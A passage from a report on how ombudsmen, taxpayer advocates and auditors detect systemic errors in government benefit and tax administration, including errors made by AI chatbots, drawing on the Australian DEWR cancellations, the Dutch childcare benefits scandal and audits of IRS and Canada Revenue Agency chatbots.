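In the second report, the Ombudsman found DEWR's approach to compensation unfair. DEWR paid people only if it thought an official using discretion would not have cancelled their benefits. It looked for evidence in its own records first and, if it found too little, asked the job seeker for more, sometimes over three years after the cancellation.

DEWR recommended compensation for 603 people straight away and asked the other 361 for information. Of those 361, 307 (85%) sent nothing. DEWR recommended payment for 37 of the 54 who did supply information, and found grounds to pay another 11 people after rechecking its own records.

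By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. That is close to two fortnights of benefit, so it probably covers little beyond the payments they had missed. People who had borrowed money or been charged penalties for missing bills had to make a separate claim, and nobody had done so. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have asked people about all their losses before deciding what to pay.

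DEWR's letters made the process harder. The first letter did not give the date of the unlawful cancellation or explain why it happened, and the letter approving compensation did not state the amount. Many recipients were already at a disadvantage. First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the agencies had cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

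Some of the agencies' other information was out of date. In February 2025, seven months into the pause, Services Australia was apparently still sending job seekers letters warning that it might cancel their payments after their next failure. DEWR had also not updated parts of the guide that officials use for these decisions.

The Ombudsman also criticised the immediate suspension of payments in the penalty zone. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures there and rejected 27% of them after speaking to the job seeker. Common reasons included illness and confusion about an appointment. By then the person had lost access to their payment, at least temporarily. The Ombudsman suggested giving people five days to respond before a suspension.

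Services Australia marked that recommendation "not accepted", saying the policy was DEWR's to decide. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations "as they pertain to the department". The exchange shows how an external ombudsman can struggle to get a practical commitment when one agency runs a service and another controls its rules. The same could happen with an AI assistant that several departments share.

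### Why the second investigation went further

The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare group, complained to the Ombudsman on 6 December 2024. When the office announced its investigation two months later, ACOSS (2025) described it as a response to that complaint. But the Ombudsman already knew about the problem when ACOSS complained, because DEWR staff had briefed the office on 27 November and DEWR's secretary had contacted the Ombudsman on 4 December.

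ACOSS had opposed the framework since 2018 and had publicly called for its suspension three days before making the complaint. That pressure may have helped bring about a broad investigation, although the published record does not show how much it influenced the decision. An individual job seeker would have found it much harder to raise the issue, because someone who received a cancellation letter had no way to tell that the official had skipped a legal step.

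Access to legal advice was probably the most important difference from Robodebt. In 2017 officials withheld doubts about the scheme's legality, whereas DEWR took its doubts to the Ombudsman. The new duty to assist cannot fully explain the difference, because it took effect more than two months after the first briefing. Still, officials probably knew the duty was coming, and it applied for most of the investigation.

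DEWR's cooperation had limits. It did not tell the Ombudsman until nearly five months after it had paused the cancellations, and the office thought it should have done so at once. It also claimed to have consulted other agencies about the 2022 law but provided no evidence. Early in the investigation it described an app that monitored the risk of misconduct by employment providers, but later admitted that the app was unfinished.

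The Ombudsman was also more willing this time to test whether the system was lawful, and the first finding of the 2025 report addressed that question. But the legal question was easier than before. The change from "must" to "may" was obvious, and DEWR had already paused the cancellations on its own lawyers' advice. These two cases don't show that the Ombudsman would find a system unlawful if the agency insisted it was lawful.

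The Royal Commission clearly influenced the Ombudsman, who cited its findings as a reason to investigate. The commission's effect on DEWR is less obvious. The external lawyers raised the problem two months after the commission reported, yet DEWR let the cancellations continue for almost ten more months.

The government has since committed A$44 million to fixing the system, much of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). On 19 October 2026, DEWR announced it would resume some paused parts of the framework. The rules on persistent failures, which include the cancellations the Ombudsman investigated, are due to return in the first quarter of 2027, according to People Matters (2026).

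## The Dutch Ombudsman and the childcare benefits scandal

In August 2017, four months after the Australian Ombudsman's first report on Robodebt, the Dutch National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, criticised the tax authority for stopping childcare benefit for about 232 families before checking whether they were entitled to it. He recommended apologies and compensation. The government took more than two years to agree to compensate the families, and tens of thousands of other parents turned out to have been treated similarly.

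### Group investigations, all-or-nothing recovery and a risk model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The benefits office (Toeslagen), a branch of the tax authority, pays it in advance and checks entitlement later, which leaves room for fraud. In 2013 it emerged that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Politicians responded by demanding tougher enforcement.

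That year the tax authority set up a team to look for businesses, such as childminding agencies, that might be helping their clients to cheat. If the team suspected an agency, the benefits office could act against all the parents who used it. Officials thereby accepted the risk of acting against honest parents who had no chance of escape, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented injustice"), the report of an inquiry by the lower house of parliament.

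The office also applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a mother received €9,000 in benefit towards childcare that cost €12,000, and could prove she had paid all but €300 of the bill, the office would reclaim the whole €9,000, not just the part related to the missing €300. If it decided she had acted with intent or gross negligence, it would also refuse her a repayment plan based on what she could afford.

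A third practice was much harder for parents to detect. The office used software, its risk classification model, to pick out applications for staff to check, and one of the model's indicators used the applicant's nationality. In its July 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("The processing of the nationality of childcare benefit applicants"), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that both this and the use of nationality in investigating organised fraud were unlawful and discriminatory.

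### The 2017 report on 232 families

The Ombudsman's investigation began with a lawyer's complaint in February 2016 that the tax authority had still not decided seven objections she had filed for three clients. She added that the benefits office had stopped payments to all 232 parents who used one childminding agency in her region. The Ombudsman decided to investigate how the whole group had been treated. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Not power play but fair play"), by his investigators van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), reconstructs what happened from letters, file notes and the office's own explanations.

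Inspectors had visited 20 childminders in November 2013 and the agency in May 2014. They found missing or doubtful timesheets, but they had looked at only 20 to 30 individual files and had not established that any parent was ineligible. On 9 July 2014 the office nevertheless recorded in its computer system that everyone's benefit would stop from 1 September. It asked the parents for evidence only after doing so.

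By law, the office should first have requested the evidence and, if necessary, sent a reminder. It could then suspend payment if it had a concrete reason for suspicion, but could end the benefit only once it had established that the parent was not entitled to it. The office told the Ombudsman that it had not asked first because parents might "create" the documents. He did not accept this, because parents could forge evidence at any stage.

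Many parents brought every document on the list to a tax office counter. One clerk noted that a couple's papers looked correct and asked colleagues to telephone if anything was missing. In October the office wrote to the parents that they had not proved all their payments. It did not say which ones, so they could hardly know what to send with an objection.

Parents could have protected their benefit for the rest of the year with a new application, but the computer system rejected any that started on 1 September. The office claimed that it would have accepted one that started on 2 September, which the lawyer disputed. The office deliberately told no one about this option. It had also put an instruction in each parent's file telling staff to promise nothing and say only that the office was still assessing the evidence. An agency could give an AI assistant much the same instruction.

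The parents filed 390 objections. The office missed the legal deadline in 160 cases (41%), by an average of 18 months, and upheld 51% of the 344 objections it had decided by November 2016. Because of the delays, a parent who won in 2016 could no longer claim for the months after September 2014. In March 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, condemned the way the office had stopped one parent's benefit.

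The Ombudsman made four recommendations. The office should follow the steps in the law and tell parents exactly which evidence was missing. It should apologise to those it had harmed and offer them some compensation. It should also use the court's ruling to recheck rejected objections and pending appeals within three months.

### How the tax authority answered

Officials discussed the apology in an internal memo to the state secretary, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017) advised that there was no legal obstacle to carefully worded letters. But officials warned that the media might treat an apology as an admission of guilt that created a moral claim to compensation. They also feared that telling parents how to claim damages would raise expectations,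 since the authority had rejected all five claims so far.

In November 2017 the authority's director-general, Jaap Uijlenbroek, replied to the Ombudsman on the state secretary's behalf. He conceded in the reply, *Uw rapport “Geen powerplay maar fair play”* (Belastingdienst, 2017), that the office had put too much weight on fighting abuse. He wrote that the first recommendation was "already practice" because in July 2016 the office had stopped ending benefits during investigations. The office would apologise case by case. Parents who thought they had suffered damage could file a claim under the ordinary rules, but he offered the group no general compensation.

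The follow-up letter shows that little changed after the Ombudsman's report. By February 2018, according to the Belastingdienst's *Reactie op uw vragen naar aanleiding van het rapport* (2018), the office had rechecked 55 closed files and granted some benefit in five. It now counted three damages claims from the group and had refused them all. It also refused to accept partial payment of childcare costs, citing the law and the Council of State's settled case law, so the all-or-nothing rule remained in place.

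Parents who objected did much better. The office had decided that 221 parents had no right to benefit for 2014. Of these, 166 objected, and 108 (65%) obtained at least part of the benefit through an objection or appeal. The 55 rechecked files may well have belonged to the parents who never objected, since 221 minus 166 is also 55. Parents with stronger cases were probably more likely to object, so the gap does not prove that the recheck was unfair. But it suggests that a promise to review old files is a poor substitute for helping people object at the time.

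The Ombudsman wrote again in April 2018 about apologies and objections, according to the Belastingdienst's reply, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018). He had no power to order a solution for the families, but after a later court ruling he again urged the new state secretary, Menno Snel, to find one, according to the tax publisher Nextens.

### From an "isolated" case to the government's resignation

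According to the parliamentary inquiry, the prevailing view after the 2017 report was that this was an isolated case and that the office had already solved the problems. The affair attracted wide public attention from September 2018. In a Tweede Kamer debate during the 2018–19 session, one MP noted that getting an apology had taken five years, six sets of parliamentary questions and reports by two ombudsmen, one of them the children's ombudsman.

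A further ruling by the Council of State led the government to appoint an advisory committee. In November 2019 the committee found that the tax authority had acted with institutional bias in the case the Ombudsman had investigated. By March 2020 the committee and the government's internal auditors had shown that the problems extended well beyond that case.

The parliamentary inquiry reported on 17 December 2020. It found breaches of fundamental principles of the rule of law and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, almost three and a half years after the Ombudsman's report. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy and public services more widely, reported in February 2024. It also faulted all three branches of the state and warned that such injustice could happen again.

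### What each body could see

| Body | What it examined | When it acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ombudsman | Letters, file notes and objections of parents at one agency | Complaint in February 2016, report in August 2017 | Some reassessments and individual apologies |
| Data protection authority | Computer systems, internal documents and staff statements | First tip in April 2017, report in July 2020 | A fine in November 2021 |
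| Administrative courts | One parent's case at a time | Rulings against the office in March 2017 and October 2019 | Benefit for some parents, then the end of the all-or-nothing rule |
| Journalists | Signs that the tax authority had used second nationality, and the regulator's answers to questions | Mainly from 2018 | Public and political pressure |
| Parliament | Ministry records and sworn testimony | MPs' questions by 2017, inquiry in 2020 | The government's resignation |

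The data protection authority got closest to the risk model, but the tax authority initially misled it. After the tip in April 2017, the regulator asked whether the tax authority used nationality to select people for checks. The tax authority replied in July that it did not, and that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants. The benefits office's director did not admit until April 2019 that this answer was wrong or incomplete.

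That month the regulator's inspectors went to the office, questioned staff, demanded documents and examined the systems. They returned in January 2020. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, complained that the tax authority had put his staff on the wrong track several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. The regulator eventually fined the tax authority €2.75 million, Nextens reported, but the fine did nothing directly for the parents.

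The courts had binding powers, yet for years they made the parents' position worse. The inquiry concluded that the law had not required the harsh all-or-nothing approach and that the administrative courts had helped keep it in place until October 2019. The benefits office could cite the courts' judgments when it refused the Ombudsman's requests for leniency.

Parliament could question ministers and senior officials under oath, but its inquiry was also limited. It did not cover blacklists or risk profiles that used nationality, and the ministries supplied information slowly and sometimes incompletely.

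### Did the Ombudsman fail?

The Ombudsman deserves more credit than the common claim that he failed gives him. He identified the unfair treatment more than two years before the advisory committee did, and he recommended the apology and compensation that the government eventually agreed to. He also gave ministers a reason to doubt that the case was isolated. In the foreword to the 2017 report, he called the case worryingly similar to one he had investigated the year before, in which the same office left 3,745 families waiting three to six months for a different child benefit.

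Some criticisms of the Ombudsman are valid. His report came 18 months after the lawyer's complaint and three years after the payments stopped. He described the duty to pay all childcare costs as a condition of the benefit and did not recommend changing that rule, although it was ruining families. He also did not recommend searching for other groups of parents whom the fraud team had targeted. The 232 families were about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 43,000 people the government later recognised as victims.

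His failure to find the risk model is easier to excuse. As far as his report shows, these parents came under suspicion because the fraud team was investigating their agency, so a careful reading of their files might have revealed nothing about the model. He asked whether the office had treated the parents properly after it suspected them, but to discover the model he would have had to ask how the office chose people to check.

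The Ombudsman might have been able to discover that staff were looking at parents' nationality. The government's internal auditors later found that staff had looked it up in the fraud team's cases. Nextens reported that a childminding agency in Eindhoven, apparently the one in the Ombudsman's investigation, had discovered in 2016 that the tax authority listed parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. The Ombudsman's report does not mention nationality. But if he had asked about it in July 2017, he would probably have received the same false answer that the data protection authority did.

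The Ombudsman has since published standards for how public bodies use data and algorithms. But the problem he did find in this case was serious enough for ministers to act on without knowing anything about the software.

### Compensation in 2026

About 69,000 people applied for redress. Each recognised victim received at least €30,000 on top of the benefit the office had wrongly reclaimed. By February 2026 the government had finished its main assessments, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). About 7,400 parents were still contesting their assessments.

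Many parents are also waiting for compensation for further losses, such as a home or a job. By March about 19,000 parents had claimed for these losses and 3,300 had been paid, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). A committee that calculated each person's actual loss had 9,000 parents waiting and would have needed 15 years to clear the queue. The government asked those parents to choose one of two faster schemes based on standard amounts.

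One of the two, run by a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up, is also behind. It completes about 300 claims a month but needs to complete at least 675 for the government to meet its end-of-2027 target of an offer to everyone entitled, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Parents there wait 180 days before anyone starts on their claim, according to a newspaper report that the MP Moinat put to the government in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). In October the government sent parliament a bill that clarifies the steps and deadlines for municipal support (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

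Van Zutphen has continued to investigate complaints about the redress scheme. One came from a parent who asked in 2021 for the file the government held on him. Officials promised it several times but never sent it. They stopped issuing such files in December 2024, three months before the government announced the change, and did not phone him, although they were supposed to. According to *Ombudsman wil dat toeslagenouders beter geïnformeerd worden*, an undated news agency story in Welingelichte Kringen, the Ombudsman found that officials should have kept their promise regardless of the new policy. He added that parents and their lawyers still receive important information late, incomplete or not at all.

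## How complaints reveal an error that an assistant repeats, and when they do not

The Dutch Ombudsman learned of 232 mistreated families because a lawyer for three clients told him the problem went further. Most independent offices depend on someone connecting individual cases to a wider problem. That connection should be easier to make when an AI assistant repeats an error, because every complaint about the error has the same cause. But people may not notice the error, and so won't complain, because an assistant's wrong answers usually look just like correct ones.

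### How an office gets from one case to a faulty system

The US taxpayer advocate's office helps individual taxpayers and also does "systemic advocacy", which means looking for faults in the IRS that affect many people. In 2020 the office spent 14% of its $222 million budget on systemic advocacy, up from 9% in 2011, according to GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Improve Reports to Congress* (2021). It spent about 76% on individual cases.

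Staff give each case an issue code, such as identity theft or lost refunds, so the office can count cases by type and compare years. Even a rise in a small category can prompt an inquiry. Cases about one kind of refund hold rose from 55 in fiscal year 2024 to 862 in 2025, out of 229,760 cases in all that year, and the office is trying to find out why. An earlier rise in cases about refunds owed to people who had died led staff and the IRS to find an error in how the agency processed one form. Those cases fell by 30% in 2025.

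Anyone, including IRS employees, can also report a suspected systemic problem online. Under IRS's *Evaluating and Reviewing Systemic Issues* (2022), a chapter of the agency's manual, an analyst assigns keywords to the report, searches for related reports, tries to speak to the sender and consults specialists if necessary. A team from across the office then decides what to do. The manual generally allows 40 working days for a recommendation, but only one or two days to act if the problem is causing severe hardship.

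The manual sets no minimum number of reports. A problem counts as systemic if it affects "multiple taxpayers", involves an IRS system or procedure, or affects taxpayers' rights. One convincing report about a faulty voicebot script could therefore be enough for the problem to count as systemic.

In fiscal year 2025 the office received 3,591 reports and closed almost all of them. It found that 827 were not systemic or could not be validated, and it turned 155 into projects. Many of the others were presumably duplicates or matters for another unit, since the manual lets analysts close reports for those reasons. The manual also warns that closing a report does not necessarily mean the problem is solved.

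Advice groups can spot patterns that their individual clients can't. The taxpayer advocate's office runs a grant programme for clinics that represent people on low incomes, and a clinic that finds the same wrong answer in five clients' files has good reason to suspect the system. ACOSS played this role for Australian job seekers. In England and Wales, designated charities can make a "super-complaint" about a harmful pattern in policing without naming an individual victim. An ombudsman with own-motion powers can investigate such a pattern, but still needs someone to report it.

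### From 38,000 cases to the annual list

Taxpayers can correct a mistake in a tax return by filing an amended return. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, delays in processing amended returns were the most common reason people asked the advocate's office for help in each of the last three fiscal years, with 36,171 cases in 2023, 48,008 in 2024 and 38,381 in 2025.

Caseworkers at the taxpayer advocate's office normally ask the IRS to speed up one client's return at a time. In 2025 the office gave many of these cases to central teams, and one team looked for the cause of the delays to individuals' returns. It found that the IRS was still deciding whether many of the returns needed closer examination. The IRS then agreed to take requests covering many taxpayers at once.

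Tax professionals had also raised a less visible problem with the office, saying that IRS letters rejecting refund claims often left out important information. Such a letter starts a two-year period for going to court. Once that period ends, the IRS can't pay the refund, even if it was wrong to refuse it, unless the two sides have agreed to extend the period.

The office checked a random sample of 100 letters and found that 30 lacked information about appealing, going to court, extending the deadline or some combination of these. The true share is probably between 22% and 40%. The IRS sent about 637,000 such letters that year. The sample covered only one of the two types of letter in that total, but if the same share of all of them were faulty, about 190,000 people would have received an incomplete letter. Few of them could have complained about the missing information, because they would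 have had to know that the letter should include it.

Collins put amended returns first on her list of the ten most serious problems. The report came out on 28 January 2026 (Taxpayer Advocate Service, *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress*, 2026). By then, the oldest cases in that year's count had been with the office for almost 16 months.

The advocate decides what goes on the list by considering the effect on taxpayers' rights, the money involved, interest from Congress and the press, and the views of local staff, along with case counts. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Introduction* (2024), which explains the method for an earlier list, calls the choice "inherently subjective in many respects". In 2025 the second most common type of case involved 34,517 people whose refunds the IRS was holding while it checked their wages. That problem did not get its own entry, although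 bad tax advice on social media did. This flexibility would help with an AI assistant, since the advocate could list a serious error that had produced hardly any cases.

The delays have since eased. The IRS closed about 200,000 amended-return cases in the 2026 filing season, and an official said the backlog for individuals was in "pretty good shape", according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Closes Thousands of Amended Returns, Reducing Huge Backlog* (2026). It is unclear how much the advocate's report contributed. The letters have been harder to change. The office had already asked the IRS to print the exact deadline on them before the report came out, and the IRS had not done so.

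### How many complaints a wrong answer produces

A simple formula shows how an assistant could make thousands of mistakes without generating many complaints:

Expected complaints = *N* × *e* × *q* × *c*

Here *N* is the number of answers the assistant gives, *e* is the share that are wrong, *q* is the share of wrong answers that users notice, and *c* is the share of those users who complain to the office.

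Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant gives 200,000 answers a year and 3% are wrong, all because of one faulty source page. One in ten users who get a wrong answer notices the error, and one in twenty of those complains. The office can expect 200,000 × 0.03 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 30 complaints a year from 6,000 wrong answers, or 2.5 a month.

Whether anyone connects these 30 complaints depends on how the taxpayer advocate's office handles them. Until August 2025, people sent paper and email requests to one of the advocate's 75 local offices. If 30 complaints arrived at random across 75 offices, about 50 offices would see none and only four or five would see more than one. The service now receives these requests centrally, so it has a much better chance of connecting them.

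Issue codes could still hide an error that an assistant repeats. The taxpayer advocate's ten most common codes describe what went wrong with someone's tax, such as a stopped refund or a missing payment. If the same voicebot caused one person to miss a deadline and misled another about a payment, the office would probably file the first complaint under deadlines and the second under payments. An office that wants to find an assistant's errors should ask every complainant where they got their information and record the answer separately from the issue code.

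Waiting for a set number of complaints can let an assistant give many wrong answers before anyone investigates. If the office in the example investigates after ten similar complaints, it will start after about four months, when the assistant has given 2,000 wrong answers. If only one user in a hundred notices the error, the tenth complaint will arrive after more than three years and 20,000 wrong answers.

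The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how common an error is. The same 30 complaints could come from 600 wrong answers if every user noticed the error. A fall in complaints doesn't prove that the agency has fixed the error either, because users may have become less likely to notice it or to complain.

### Who notices and who complains

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), by the American scholars Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, describes how people get from an injury to a complaint. A person must recognise that something has harmed them (naming), hold a person or body responsible (blaming) and ask them for a remedy (claiming). The scholars thought many people drop out at the first step.

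Another study from the same period, Miller and Sarat's *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, surveyed American households about their disputes. About 72% of those with a grievance took it up with the other side, but only 29% did so when the grievance was about discrimination. These people already knew they had a grievance, so the figures don't measure the first step, recognizing the grievance. They suggest that even people who know someone has wronged them often don't complain, especially when they might expect a complaint to fail or cause them trouble.

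Reporting rates can also differ widely between places. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2024), Liu, Bhandaram and Garg studied residents' reports to city authorities in New York and Chicago about problems such as damaged trees. Because unreported problems are hard to count, they looked at how quickly further reports followed the first report of the same problem. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems about three times as fast as others. An ombudsman could try the same method on complaints about an assistant, although a wrong answer is much harder to notice than a fallen branch.

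Some people also get more help with complaining than others. In Australia, most of the people whom DEWR asked for information about their cancelled benefits sent nothing, although they might have received money. People in detention may have no private way to complain. Those who do reach an independent office have often been referred by someone else. GAO found that other parts of the IRS referred almost half of the cases the taxpayer advocate received between 2011 and 2020. Congressional offices referred about 20% of its cases in 2025.

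Referrals from within the IRS could fall if AI assistants replace employees. An employee who hears that a caller can't pay the rent may suggest contacting the advocate, but an assistant will do so only if the agency has configured it to. An assistant could therefore reduce complaints without reducing the problems that cause them. The agency could prevent this by having the assistant give the advocate's contact details whenever a user mentions hardship or says an answer is wrong.

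### The same mistake for everyone

Suppose the 6,000 wrong answers came from hundreds of clerks who each made different mistakes. The office might receive 30 complaints about unrelated errors, and each would look like an isolated lapse. If one faulty page caused all 6,000, the 30 complaints would describe the same mistake and lead back to that page, giving the office much stronger evidence from the same number of complaints.

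But users have more trouble noticing an error when the assistant repeats it. People often discover that a clerk was wrong when they call again and a colleague tells them something different. If they ask an assistant again, it will usually draw on the same faulty page. This applies less to random errors by the language model, which may not recur the second time.

A related problem is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models employers choosing among job applicants. It shows that employers can make worse hires overall if they all adopt one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. When employers judge separately, one can hire a good applicant whom another has wrongly rejected.

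In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues used the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same person gets a bad result from every system that judges them. They found that training systems on the same data made this more common. A follow-up by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), examined systems already in use. Some people got a wrong result from every available system, and improvements to individual systems rarely helped them.

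Someone who doubts a government assistant's answer might check it with a commercial chatbot. This could help if the fault is in the assistant's configuration, but both may make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even those from different companies. The figure could be quite different for government assistants, since the study used test questions rather than requests for benefits advice. An office that uses one model to check another should still have a person with legal knowledge check some of the answers.

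### Reading a random sample

An office with access to an assistant's conversations can read a random sample of transcripts and compare the answers with the law, without waiting for users to notice an error.

If 3% of answers are wrong, each transcript has a 97% chance of being correct, and the chance that *n* transcripts are all correct is 0.97 to the power *n*. The office wants that chance to be no more than 5%. Solving for *n* gives ln(0.05)/ln(0.97), or about 98.4, so reading 99 transcripts gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At ten minutes each, that takes about 17 hours. In the example above, the office could find a fault in that time that would produce only 30 complaints in a year.

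The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every error. If readers catch only half, the office needs 199 transcripts. If they mark answers against the agency's own guidance and the guidance is wrong, they will miss the error however many transcripts they read. A sample of 99 also gives only a rough estimate of how common the error is. Three errors in 99 transcripts would be consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 9%.

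Finding rare errors requires much larger samples. To have the same chance of finding a mistake that occurs in one answer in a thousand, the office would have to read 2,995 transcripts. But if the mistake occurred only in answers about appeals, and affected 5% of them, the office could sample only those conversations and read 59. A complaint or a call from an advice clinic can show the office which conversations to choose, much as tax professionals pointed the taxpayer advocate to the refund letters.

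The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz called these two approaches "fire alarms" and "police patrols" in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a paper about how Congress watches government agencies. In a police patrol, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work themselves. With fire alarms, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and then respond to the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because patrols spend time on matters that bother nobody and still miss violations that bother people. They did not think this left poorer people unprotected, since even disadvantaged groups often had someone to speak for them.

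Their argument works well for faults that users notice. A caller stuck in a loop with a voicebot knows that something is wrong, and enough such callers will complain to reveal the problem. The argument works badly for a believable wrong deadline, because neither the user nor an advocacy group may know that anything is wrong. Independent offices that have relied mainly on complaints will need to do more patrolling to find such errors.

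### Software that groups complaints

AI could make complaints more useful by grouping them by meaning. It could put "the chat said I had until June" with "your website gave me the wrong date", even if staff had filed them under different codes. *AI, Small Voices and Access to Justice*, an article from FHIO, a British ombudsman scheme for furniture and home improvements, lists finding similar complaints and emerging trends among the uses of AI. It gives no measured results, and it says investigators must check the software's output against the original evidence.

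Older software can already organise large numbers of complaints. Bastani, Namavari and Shaffer (2019) used topic modelling, a statistical method, to sort complaints sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator. The method grouped complaints by the words they shared, without anyone defining the categories first. The study does not show that software can find a new fault sooner than experienced staff would.

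An office could use its own records to test software that groups similar complaints. The taxpayer advocate, for example, knows that many of the cases about dead people's refunds came from a fault in processing one form. Staff could give the software the old complaints in the order they arrived and see when it first groups the cases caused by that fault, and how many false patterns it reports along the way. Each false pattern takes staff time to investigate. False patterns may also become more common as people use AI to draft complaints, since letters from the same tool can sound alike even when the problems are unrelated.

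## Testing a government AI system: auditors, inspectors general and the skills they need

Inspectors general and public auditors examine agencies without waiting for complaints, so they are well placed to find errors that users don't notice. In 2025 two of them tested tax agencies' chatbots, one in the United States and one in Canada. Both found faults using methods that needed little technical expertise, but neither could tell how often the chatbots misled people.

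### What an inspector general can see but not run

US inspectors general get their powers from the Inspector General Act of 1978, now part of the U.S. Code. *Authority of Inspector General*, a section of the code, gives each of them timely access to all records available to the agency that relate to its programmes. Other laws can restrict this access only if they expressly limit what inspectors general may see. For an AI assistant, those records should include its configuration and any conversations the agency has kept.

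The company that supplies the assistant may hold some of the evidence. Inspectors general can subpoena documents and data from outsiders, but their general subpoena power does not cover testimony, so a company might have to hand over its logs but not have to let its engineers explain them. In *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018), the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform backed a bill to extend the power to testimony.

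An agency's head has general supervision over the inspector general but may not stop an audit or a subpoena, according to the Inspector General Act as published by the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG). The president can dismiss the inspectors general at large departments. The U.S. Code requires inspectors general to send their recommendations to the agency's head and to Congress, and to post them online within three days.

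The Act also has a faster procedure for "particularly serious or flagrant problems" (as quoted by OpenJurist). The inspector general reports such a problem immediately to the agency's head, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general rarely use this "seven-day letter". They could use it if an assistant were giving thousands of people the wrong appeal deadline, but the letter would only inform Congress, without obliging the agency to correct the answer.

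Inspectors general could not take over the configuration of an agency's assistant. The Inspector General Act forbids an agency to transfer "program operating responsibilities" to them, and writing the assistant's instructions would almost certainly count as one. They could still test a draft configuration before launch and comment on it, much as the Act already has them review proposed laws and regulations that affect their agency.

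Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, made the same distinction when an MP asked whether the tax agency should replace its chatbot. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, she replied, "That's a management decision."

### 206 paths through a tax chatbot

The IRS's Automated Collection System deals with people who owe tax or have not filed returns. Its chatbot, in use since December 2021, gives preprogrammed answers and can transfer users to a live chat with an employee. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) tested the chatbot in March 2025 and published the results in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

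Because the answers were fixed, the auditors could follow the chatbot's menus from the first prompt to the last. They tested 206 of these paths and found 29 (14%) with answers that needed improvement, such as a broken link or a form without instructions for completing it. They also typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of them (83%), the chatbot either did not recognise the term or gave an insufficient answer. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced lines of programming code. The Spanish version had no search box.

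These percentages give every path through the chatbot's menus equal weight, whether one person or thousands follow it each month, so they do not measure users' experience. The report also does not describe an agreed list of correct answers, so an answer that was clear and complete but legally wrong might have passed.

The auditors could not use the agency's own data to fill these gaps. The IRS had no performance measures for the collection system's chat tools, although it made live chat permanent in June 2025. The system's reports showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, when the limit was three. They also contained 635,684 outcome codes for 613,056 chats, because employees sometimes entered several codes or none.

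By these codes, 46% of live chats were resolved. Leaving out people who gave up before reaching an employee, as the IRS normally does, would raise the figure to 58% (290,181 of 498,846). A chat also counts as resolved if the employee refers the taxpayer to another part of the IRS. Neither figure measures whether the taxpayer got a correct answer.

The chatbot asked users whether its information was helpful, then thanked them and said the agency was collecting their feedback to improve the service. When TIGTA asked for the results, officials said they did not collect or review the feedback.

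The IRS accepted all nine recommendations. Lia Colbert, the official responsible, said the chat programme had expanded rapidly during a period of workforce changes and needed better measures (Bramwell, 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). The agency said it had corrected the broken links and poor answers and had asked its supplier to add a Spanish search box. It also planned to introduce, by October 2026, a broader measure of how many enquiries it resolves. The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants that measure to cover the quality of the help, not just whether a taxpayer reached an employee or a bot.

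TIGTA told the IRS about the chatbot's faults three months after finding them, but the public had to wait 15 months. The audit also excluded voicebots. GAO counted 11 voicebots and two chatbots that the IRS offered to the public. Together they had nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from about five million the year before. Judging by the call figures, most were probably with the voicebots.

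### Six questions for Charlie

Hogan's staff at the Office of the Auditor General of Canada included a chatbot in a larger audit of the Canada Revenue Agency's telephone service, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). They made 167 calls between February and May 2025 and asked general questions about tax and benefits. Employees accurately answered 17% of questions about individual taxes, 56% of those about benefits and 54% of those about business taxes.

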